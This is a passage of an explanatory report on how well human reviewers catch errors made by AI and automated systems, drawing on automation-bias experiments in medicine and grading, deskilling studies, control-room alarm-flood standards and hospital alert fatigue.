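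Few of the other reviewers had all of this. The Polish clerks could talk to the person but had huge caseloads and worked under a policy that treated their discretion as a problem. The ICO's hiring manager could open any candidate's answers but had too many candidates to read them all. In Robodebt, the agency no longer asked for the payslips that would have shown its averages were wrong. Spanish police come closest to the screeners in what they know about a case, but they can correct a score in only one direction.

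If we treat the recalculated score as the right answer, Allegheny's screeners still caught only 43% of the wrong flags. They also overrode about a third of all flags, so they must have rejected many that the tool had calculated correctly. Not all of those rejections were mistakes, because the county didn't expect screeners to follow every score, and they also had to consider recent investigations and the staff available. They overrode wrong flags nine percentage points more often than flags in general, which is modest evidence of judgement.

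The fault was also often mild, and the recalculated score, though better, was still only a prediction about a child. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied past decisions, so they couldn't change one condition at a time to learn whether records, time, training or authority mattered most. Their data end in December 2017, when the tool had been in use for 17 months and the screeners still had experience of working without it. The data don't show whether people who started the job after the tool arrived would be as good at noticing its mistakes.

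## Whether reviewers notice when the system is wrong

Allegheny's screeners overrode 43% of the wrong flags and about a third of all flags. The first figure alone is weak evidence of their judgement, because someone tossing a coin would override half of the wrong flags and half of the right ones. Psychologists compare the override rates for wrong and right flags using signal detection theory, which treats review as picking out a signal, here a wrong output, from a background of right ones.

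### Catching errors and making them

The theory assumes that every case leaves the reviewer more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some of them look fine and some right outputs look odd. The reviewer overrides when the suspicion passes a threshold. If H is the catch rate and F the false override rate, the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is

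d′ = z(H) − z(F).

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.6. A reviewer who overrides wrong and right outputs equally often has a d′ of 0 and can't tell them apart. Allegheny's screeners have a d′ of roughly 0.3 if we treat the recalculated scores as the right answers. That is low, though they had more to consider than whether the score was correct.

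Sensitivity (d′) and threshold are separate. Better information about the case can raise sensitivity. A manager who counts how often the recruiter departs from the ranking probably raises only the threshold, so the recruiter overrides fewer outputs, both correct and incorrect.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to interview an applicant, and gets 5% of them wrong. Because each decision has only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or creates one. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 5%, which gives a d′ of 1.9, corrects 30 of the 50 errors. But the reviewer also overrides 5% of the 950 right answers, which creates 47.5 errors on average, so the total rises from 50 to 67.5.

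As with the recruiter's 400 applicants, review helps only if it corrects more errors than it adds. If p is the tool's error rate, the reviewer corrects a share pH of all decisions and spoils a share (1 − p)F. Setting the two equal gives the break-even false override rate:

F = pH / (1 − p).

If a system gets 5% of its answers wrong and a reviewer corrects 60% of those errors, the reviewer can wrongly change at most about 3.2% of the right answers before doing more harm than good. The reviewer would therefore have to leave alone almost 97 of every 100 right answers.

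The same reviewer could do better by overriding the tool only when very suspicious, even without getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Under the usual assumption that suspicion is normally distributed, with equal spread for right and wrong outputs, the best threshold for a d′ of 1.9 gives a catch rate of about 27% and a false override rate of about 0.6%. The reviewer then corrects about 14 errors and adds about 6, which reduces the total to 42. Review can therefore help here, but even at the most accurate threshold the reviewer misses nearly three quarters of the tool's errors.

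Every error counts equally in these totals. In the original example, review would still be worthwhile if each error it corrected was more than about 1.6 times as harmful as each error it added.

### Forty heart sounds

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment on what reviewers do when a system that has worked well breaks down. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Of the rest, 19 were resident doctors, still working under supervision, and 11 were experienced physicians.

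Each participant listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified each as normal or abnormal. Every recording came with an AI recommendation and two pictures of the sound. The participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate when its makers validated it. In fact, the researchers had set the recommendations by hand, in four blocks of ten. Nine were right in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with pictures from a different recording, to give attentive participants another sign that something was wrong.

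Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half classified the sound first and said how confident they were, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think for themselves. It also let the researchers measure how well this group did without help.

Across both groups, final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Harder recordings or tiredness can't explain the drop, because unaided accuracy showed no significant change over the four blocks. In the second and third blocks, the AI was right 60% and 50% of the time. Participants did better than the AI in those blocks but worse than the unaided baseline, which means they noticed some of its mistakes and adopted others.

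While the system was working, the participants' overrides made them less accurate than the AI. It got nine of the first ten sounds right, and they got about 81% right. They must have rejected between almost 10% and about 21% of its right answers, depending on how many of them caught its one error. People checking facts with an AI's help made a similar mistake in an experiment that one of its researchers described to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. They could see the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true, but when the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone.

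In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so participants' accuracy was also the rate at which they caught errors. They scored 58%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who judged the sound before seeing the AI's answer caught 52% of the errors, and those who saw the AI's answer first caught 65%. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, this is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit. Because unaided accuracy had not fallen in the group that judged first, its members must often have recorded the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one.

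Few participants realised that the system had failed. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. In the group that judged first, participants lost confidence in their first answers sooner than they lost trust in the AI, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

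The participants couldn't examine a patient or see other test results, either of which could help a doctor on a ward catch a mistake. But wards also have interruptions and time pressure, which would probably make mistakes easier to miss. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A real fault might be subtler than a slide to zero, or come and go. The high share of students is less of a concern, because taking work experience or self-rated skill into account did not change the results.

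### Judging first and being warned

Mitchell and colleagues recommend something like cognitive forcing for people who supervise AI agents. Schlicker's team had expected it to work, citing an earlier paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which found that such procedures can reduce overreliance on AI. But in Everett's trial, too, clinicians who gave their own diagnosis first scored slightly lower than those who saw the AI's first. GPT-4 was usually right in that trial, so deferring to it helped. In the last block of the heart-sound study, judging first still didn't help, even though deferring was always a mistake.

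One reason may be that reviewers who form their own opinion first can see that they disagree with the system, but not who is right. Suppose a doctor classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that the two make mistakes independently. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the probability that the AI is right and the doctor wrong is proportional to 0.96 × 0.20, and the probability of the reverse is proportional to 0.04 × 0.80, so the odds favour the AI by six to one. Given those beliefs, it is sensible for the doctor to defer in the individual case, but a mistake to keep believing that the AI is right 96% of the time.

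Training has not solved the problem either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. The researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice to some of the physicians on three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. It does show that people who have studied AI's weaknesses can still follow its wrong advice, which matters for Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

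### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

More experienced reviewers are somewhat better at noticing when the system is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a BI-RADS category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

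| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups performed almost the same when the system's suggestions were right. An employer who watched them only while the system worked would not be able to tell which groups could cope with its mistakes.

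The right-hand column is a strict catch rate, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but picked another wrong BI-RADS category still counted as incorrect. The figures also don't include readings without a suggestion, so they don't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists at every level can be misled, but it doesn't reliably show how often this happens in a clinic.

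The least experienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that made the image look more suspicious than it was. A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found the same weakness. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless features. Of 30 scans with such false marks, inexperienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times.

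### When a colleague makes the same mistake

Reviewers might defer to a machine because it is a machine, or because they tend to defer to advice from anyone. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this on 1,339 Greek schoolteachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (PNAS Nexus, 2026). Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with its five answers marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own grades.

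A teacher who left the proposed 5 unchanged would be three points away from the fair grade. When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. Their grades were off by 1.6 points on average, compared with 1.4 if they thought a colleague had given it. Adjusting for differences between the teachers raises the effect of the AI label to 0.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5), or 22% of the average gap with the colleague label. When the proposed grade was too generous, the gap was 1.8 points with the AI label and 1.9 with the colleague label, which is not a significant difference.

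The more worrying result is that teachers stopped well over a point short of the fair grade on average, whoever had proposed the 5, even though they could count the correct answers. Some of this may have been deliberate, since teachers commented that they also consider a student's circumstances when they grade. The stakes were also low, with a single exercise to grade and a 50-cent donation to charity for each completed survey.

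Goulas and colleagues attribute the label's effect mainly to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent. This part of the paper is hard to follow. It also reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both situations, and that they gave these ratings after choosing their grades. The finding about harsh grades doesn't depend on this explanation.

Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Much of what we call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. If so, a second reviewer who can see the first one's verdict is also prone to defer to it. That is a good reason for the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match separately.

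### Why rare errors are harder to catch

The systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than people would tolerate at work. Half of the heart-sound recommendations were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 test suggestions for mammograms. Reviewers in real jobs may have more information and more reason to care, which should help them. But the systems they oversee also make errors less often, which makes each error harder to catch.

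Part of the reason is the threshold for calling an output wrong. A slightly odd output is probably an error if half of the tool's outputs are wrong, but it is probably correct if only one in a hundred is wrong. In the second case, a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should leave it alone. The table gives the best thresholds for the reviewer with a d′ of 1.9, counting all of the reviewer's mistakes equally.

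| Tool's error rate | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 30% | 69% | 8% |
| 5% | 27% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 7% | 0.04% |

The reviewer's ability to spot errors is the same in every row. A recruiter who catches 7% of the errors instead of 27% after the employer buys a better tool has responded correctly to the change, though the employer might suspect laziness. To get more of the remaining errors caught, the employer has to accept more false overrides or give the recruiter better information.

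People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study published in 2005 by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues, people doing laboratory searches modelled on baggage screening missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Cancers are also rare in breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, ordinary reading without AI found 5 cancers per 1,000 women, according to Sánchez. Test sets contain many more. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used one in which half of the women had cancer, to study how such a high share affects radiologists. Radiologists may catch a smaller share of cancers in a clinic than they do in a test set like that.

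The other part of the reason is that attention declines over time. Research on this decline, called the vigilance decrement, began in the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour, and Bainbridge later warned of a similar problem in operators watching a display where little happens. Reviewing an AI system's recommendations might hold attention better, because the reviewer has to answer every case. But after a few hundred correct recommendations, clicking "confirm" takes very little attention.

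### Whether reviewers lose the skill

If experienced radiologists catch twice as many wrong suggestions as beginners, it matters whether working with AI erodes the skill that comes with experience. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark likely growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Sánchez reports that the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

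The doctors were experienced. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that detection had fallen in several centres and among most of the doctors.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, offered another explanation to Science Media Centre España. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* reported that Osmani also doubted that doctors with more than 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may have behaved differently when the AI was off without being less able.

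Another weakness is that the patients in the two periods may have differed. After the AI was introduced, doctors performed fewer than half of the colonoscopies without it. If they tended to leave it off for simpler cases, detection in those cases would be lower even if their skill had not changed.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, accept the fall but call it "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The letter argues that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading, and recommends regular practice with it switched off. That proviso covers most of what an overseer does.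 A doctor who has stopped searching for growths is badly placed to find the ones the AI misses. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that better trials must first determine whether the effect is genuine.

Other studies have not found that doctors lose skill after using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. On its measure of polyp detection, the seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. They scored 36.3% after it was removed, which was not significantly different from their starting score. The six experienced doctors showed no significant change. *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, defends a long-term study that also found no evidence of lost skill,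 but the doctors in that study worked both with and without AI throughout, which makes the effects hard to separate. AI may even help beginners. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) studied six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies.

The fall in the Polish centres therefore justifies measuring doctors' unaided performance, but it isn't yet a reason to expect a decline. In all of these studies, the doctor still holds the camera and looks at the bowel. A recruiter who reads only the applications a tool has ranked highly gets much less practice. Schlicker and colleagues note that having people judge before they see the AI's answer may help preserve their skill, even though it didn't raise their catch rate. It would also take more time.

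### Which errors people do catch

Reviewers are most likely to notice an error when they can check the output against something the system didn't supply. Allegheny's screeners could open a family's records and find a history that the tool had counted as zero. Participants judging heart sounds could check the AI only against their own hearing, which many stopped trusting. Having the evidence isn't always enough, as the Greek teachers showed with the answers in front of them.

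How much effort checking takes also seems to matter. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in breast screening and colonoscopy because it points to a spot that the doctor can quickly inspect, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would fit the Swedish trial, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. People prone to automation bias can still do better with a good system than without it, because its right answers help them more often than its wrong ones mislead them.

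But a system that marks suspicious spots can also fail by leaving a cancer unmarked. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they read 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. For the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. Their eyes also settled on fewer points and for slightly less time.

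The radiologists coped better with false marks. Of 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they cleared 39%, up from 21% without it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) concluded that radiologists handle such marks well, which is generous, because they still wanted to recall most of these healthy women for more tests. With the AI, the radiologists caught 39% of both kinds of error, but it made them worse only at finding the cancers it had missed.

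The scores beside the marks may explain this. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers saw something suspicious on their own. The AI marked three areas but scored them at only 35%, 35% and 10%, and with those marks only two readers saw something suspicious. A low score can reassure a reader who is already looking at that spot, whereas a reader who sees no mark is given no reason to look there. The study was small and its cases were unusually difficult, so the size of these effects in ordinary screening is uncertain.

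Reviewers are worst at noticing when a system works badly overall. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge how well it worked across a hospital.

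Reviewers may miss an AI's mistakes even when they can see the results. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments in which an AI sorted patients with an invented disease by whether they would respond strongly or weakly to a treatment. In the first, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors judged it more effective in the patients the AI had labelled strong responders. In the second, the treatment had no effect, and the doctors didn't notice even though they could see how many patients had recovered.

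These results suggest that the recruiter with 400 applicants would catch some errors much more easily than others. If the tool ranks an unqualified person third, the recruiter will open the file and has a fair chance of seeing the problem. If it ranks an excellent applicant 350th, the recruiter sees nothing on the screen that would justify a second look, and even a hundred such mistakes with the same cause would look like ordinary rejections. The tool's maker could lower its threshold to put forward more doubtful applicants, much as Taib and colleagues advise makers of mammography software to minimize missed cancers. Taib and colleagues also warn against adding prompts, because readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none.

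## Alarms and workload: evidence from control rooms

Extra marks on mammograms slowed readers by a few seconds per case. In an industrial control room, where one operator may watch a whole plant, warnings can arrive faster than anyone can read them. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have had this problem for decades, and their engineers have written rules for what an alarm must do and how many one person can handle.

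### What an alarm must do

An alarm is an audible or visible signal of a malfunction or other abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. Suppose a tank is filling and will overflow in fifteen minutes. The operator needs about five minutes to find the cause and close the right valve, so an alarm now is useful. An alarm one minute before the overflow would come too late. If the operator had no way to stop the flow, the signal would only report a problem they couldn't fix, and if they were filling the tank on purpose, it would be a distraction.

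Many warnings on computer screens fail this test. A message that a pump has started as planned isn't an alarm and belongs in a log. A banner telling a recruiter that AI can make mistakes isn't an alarm either, because it appears on every application and calls for no specific action on any of them.

### Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and the operators cut back the emergency supply because they believed, from an instrument reading, that the system was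 too full. Part of the reactor core melted.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the commission, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." Steven Shorrock, a human factors specialist, writes that the printer that logged the alarms ran more than two hours behind.

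The accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, developed more slowly. On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire and disturbed several units. Staff kept one unit running. The control system showed one of its valves as open, but the valve was shut, so liquid built up over several hours until it reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke there, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

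The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that the two operators at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery received 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system had 2,040 alarms, and its designers had given 87% of them high priority, so the label was almost useless for choosing between them. HSE's case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excessive alarms as one of several causes, along with screens that gave no overview of the process, inadequate maintenance, and staff trying to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

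Alarm floods therefore explain only part of either accident. In both, the operators also had wrong information about the critical valve. The alarms signalled consequences, such as abnormal pressures and levels, and the operators had to work out the cause from these. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had more time to think, but they would still have had to doubt what the panel showed about the valve.

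### The rules that followed

IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, draws two lessons about alarms from Milford Haven. Each alarm should have a documented response, and there should be no more alarms than the operator can effectively monitor. Both lessons became part of *EEMUA 191*, a guide that a British association of industrial equipment users first published in 1999. The American standard *ISA-18.2* followed in 2009, and the international standard *IEC 62682*, which is based on it, came out in 2014.

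These documents have engineers review every proposed alarm, a process called rationalisation. They record each alarm's possible causes, what will happen if nobody acts, what the operator should do, and how much time there is to do it. If they can't name a response, they remove the alarm. They prioritise the rest by how serious the consequences are and how soon they will follow. A common target is about 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low.

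Engineers also suppress redundant alarms. When a pump stops, the low flow, low pressure and low level that follow can each set off an alarm, although the operator has only one problem to solve. The system can hide these expected alarms and show only the one for the stopped pump. It can also ignore small fluctuations around a limit, so that a level hovering around a 90% limit doesn't set off the same alarm repeatedly.

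*EEMUA 191* judges the rates that remain as follows, for one operator.

| Situation | Alarms | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fewer than 1 in 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| Normal running | 1 in 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Normal running | 1 in 2 minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
| Normal running | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| First 10 minutes after an upset | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |
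| First 10 minutes after an upset | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| First 10 minutes after an upset | More than 100 | Excessive; the operator will probably stop using the alarms |

*ISA-18.2* has similar targets. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and sets a target of less than 1% of an operator's time in floods, or about 14 minutes a day. Even if Milford Haven's two operators had divided the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes.

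### How well the limits are supported

The limits come mainly from surveys of working plants and the judgement of experienced engineers. Surveys can show that operators struggle when alarms are frequent, but not that performance falls sharply at ten alarms in ten minutes rather than at eight or fifteen. *ISA-18.2* describes its targets as approximate.

Simple arithmetic suggests they are about right. If an operator needs two minutes to understand an alarm and respond, one alarm every ten minutes takes up a fifth of the working day, and one every two minutes takes up all of it. But the result depends on the response time, which might be ten seconds for a familiar alarm and half an hour for a strange one.

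The average rate also does not show when alarms occur. A plant could meet the target of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, with 100 alarms in one 15-minute period and 44 spread over the rest of the day. *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, from the consultancy Human Reliability, calls the average the metric that grabs attention. It is a useful sign of overall workload, because an operator who spends the shift answering alarms has little time left to control the plant before problems develop.

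The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* says that many companies may need to cut alarms by a factor of ten to meet *EEMUA 191*. It says that companies struggle to do this while preserving operators' situation awareness, and that they should consider more than the number of alarms. An engineer could meet any numerical target by deleting alarms at random, but the operator would then have a poor idea of what was happening.

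### Running a simulated plant in Turin

There have been few experiments on alarm design. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the more realistic ones, at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy. In it, 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and has 80 alarms. Each had three screens showing an overview of the process, a diagram of the section they had opened, and the alarm list.

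The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 23, each with more support than the one before.

| Group | Alarm list | Written procedures | AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Red, orange or yellow by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Red, orange or yellow by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Red, orange or yellow by priority | On screen | Yes |

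After up to 45 minutes of training, all participants dealt with three faults in the same order. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup and turn down a pump in the meantime. In the third, a cooling system failed, which produced an alarm flood. The reactor began to overheat, and the participant had to control its temperature for 18 minutes while a colleague in the plant fixed the cause.

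The colours seem to have helped in the flood. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 87 of the participants. With coloured priorities, fewer people let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034), and the temperature took longer to rise sharply (p = 0.002). In the two easier scenarios, the colours made no significant difference to errors or recovery times.

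The researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups without correcting for how many they made. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results, and they found seven, so the colours probably had some effect, though the result for errors is weak by itself. The number of alarms in the flood did not differ significantly between the groups, but people coped better when they could see which alarms mattered. This supports the Energy Institute's advice to consider more than the number of alarms.

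Participants noticed the difference too. When asked after the flood how well the system helped them tell priorities apart, those with white alarms rated it 2.2 out of 5 on average, and those with colours and paper procedures rated it 4.1.

Moving the procedures from paper to a screen made little difference. *Human factors in alarm response procedures* (Amazu, Mcgrory and colleagues, 2024) found, in a comparison of 46 participants, that they had slightly better situation awareness with paper and preferred it.

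The AI advice helped more in the two easy scenarios than in the flood, where people needed it more. The AI detected a fault, warned of the likely consequences and recommended a few specific steps. In both easy scenarios, participants with the AI reacted and recovered faster than those who had only the on-screen procedures. In the flood, the only significant difference was that participants with the AI acknowledged more alarms. The AI covered only part of the process for this fault, because its designers had found it impractical to model the whole plant. The flood also always came last, when participants were probably tired. The experiment therefore can't settle whether AI advice can help in a flood.

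Evidence on workload is mixed. On a standard questionnaire, people with and without the AI reported about the same overall workload, though those with it were less frustrated. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, found that, among 41 participants, pupils were 5% to 9% smaller in those using the AI, which they interpret as lower mental effort. But pupils also respond to light, and the two groups looked at different screens, which may account for some of the difference. Differences in heart rate and skin conductance were not significant.

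Less effort isn't always good for an overseer. When the researchers asked participants during the scenarios what was happening and what would happen next, those with the AI scored lower for situation awareness. But some questions differed. For example, people without the AI had to say which alarm to check first, while people with it had to say what the AI's advice was about. The lower scores are a reason for concern, but they don't establish that the AI made people less aware.

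In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, a supervisor told participants during an alarm flood to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but they all kept attending to the others. Some participants overlooked the AI's suggestions at first. Others tried to follow both the AI and the written procedure, thought the two conflicted, and stopped following the AI. An organisation that plans to cope with alarm floods by telling staff to ignore unimportant alarms should first check whether staff can do this.

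Students with an hour's training may cope worse than operators who have known a plant for years and recognise its nuisance alarms. The students also faced no consequences if the reactor overheated. The comparisons between groups are more informative than the absolute results, and researchers would need to repeat them with working operators.

### Hospital alarms and overridden alerts

Hospitals have far more false alarms than a well-run plant. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes from those beds alone, a higher rate than *EEMUA 191* calls manageable. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 89% were false.

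Nurses appear to respond more slowly as useless alarms accumulate. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they took longer to respond when they had had more alarms needing no action in the previous two hours. The nurses may have been right to wait, because 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on the ward needed no action. The study was observational, so it can't exclude other causes, such as busier shifts.

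When doctors prescribe drugs, software alerts them to allergies, interactions and high doses, and they can override the alerts. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined alerts in outpatient care and found that clinicians overrode about half, and that about half of those overrides were appropriate.

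A hospital that tried to reduce overrides by demanding a written reason for each would therefore burden doctors who were right as well as those who were wrong. Removing bad alerts seems more promising. In a study of 112 primary care clinicians, Jessica Ancker and colleagues found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. But clinicians didn't become less responsive to newly introduced alerts over time, which suggests that the number and repetition of alerts matter more than how long people have worked with them.

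### False alarms and misses

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose a detector sounds an alarm in 95% of dangerous minutes and 1% of harmless ones. If one minute in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 minutes will produce 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 9% of the alarms will be true. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more dangerous minutes.

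False alarms and misses affect people differently. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work while it is silent. In a laboratory experiment published in 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that misses reduced only reliance, as one would expect, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance.

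In earlier experiments by James Bliss and colleagues, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. When 25% were true, they responded to about 25% of all alarms. This is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones, because they will miss about three quarters of the real emergencies.

False alarms don't always make people stop responding. Wickens and colleagues studied warnings of possible collisions at five American air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no less likely to respond to true ones. Controllers often acted before the warning came. They could see the aircraft on their displays, so they could quickly check each warning and had little need to guess from past experience whether it was true. A false alarm probably does less damage when the overseer can check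 it in a few seconds.

### How many reviewers 1,000 cases need

Alarm engineers compare the demand on an operator with the time available. An employer or public agency can do the same for reviewers. Suppose an agency's AI system makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a proper review takes six minutes. The reviews take 6,000 minutes in total. If each reviewer has seven hours, or 420 minutes, of actual reviewing time, the agency needs

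6,000 ÷ 420 = 14.3,

which means 15 reviewers. If it employs three, they have 1,260 minutes between them, or 76 seconds per case.

Reviewers who need six minutes for a case cannot do the same work in 76 seconds by being more conscientious. Three reviewers could spend the full six minutes on each of 210 cases a day and leave 790 unreviewed, or they could glance at all 1,000. The second option would look better in the agency's records, but the first might catch more mistakes if the agency chose the 210 cases well.

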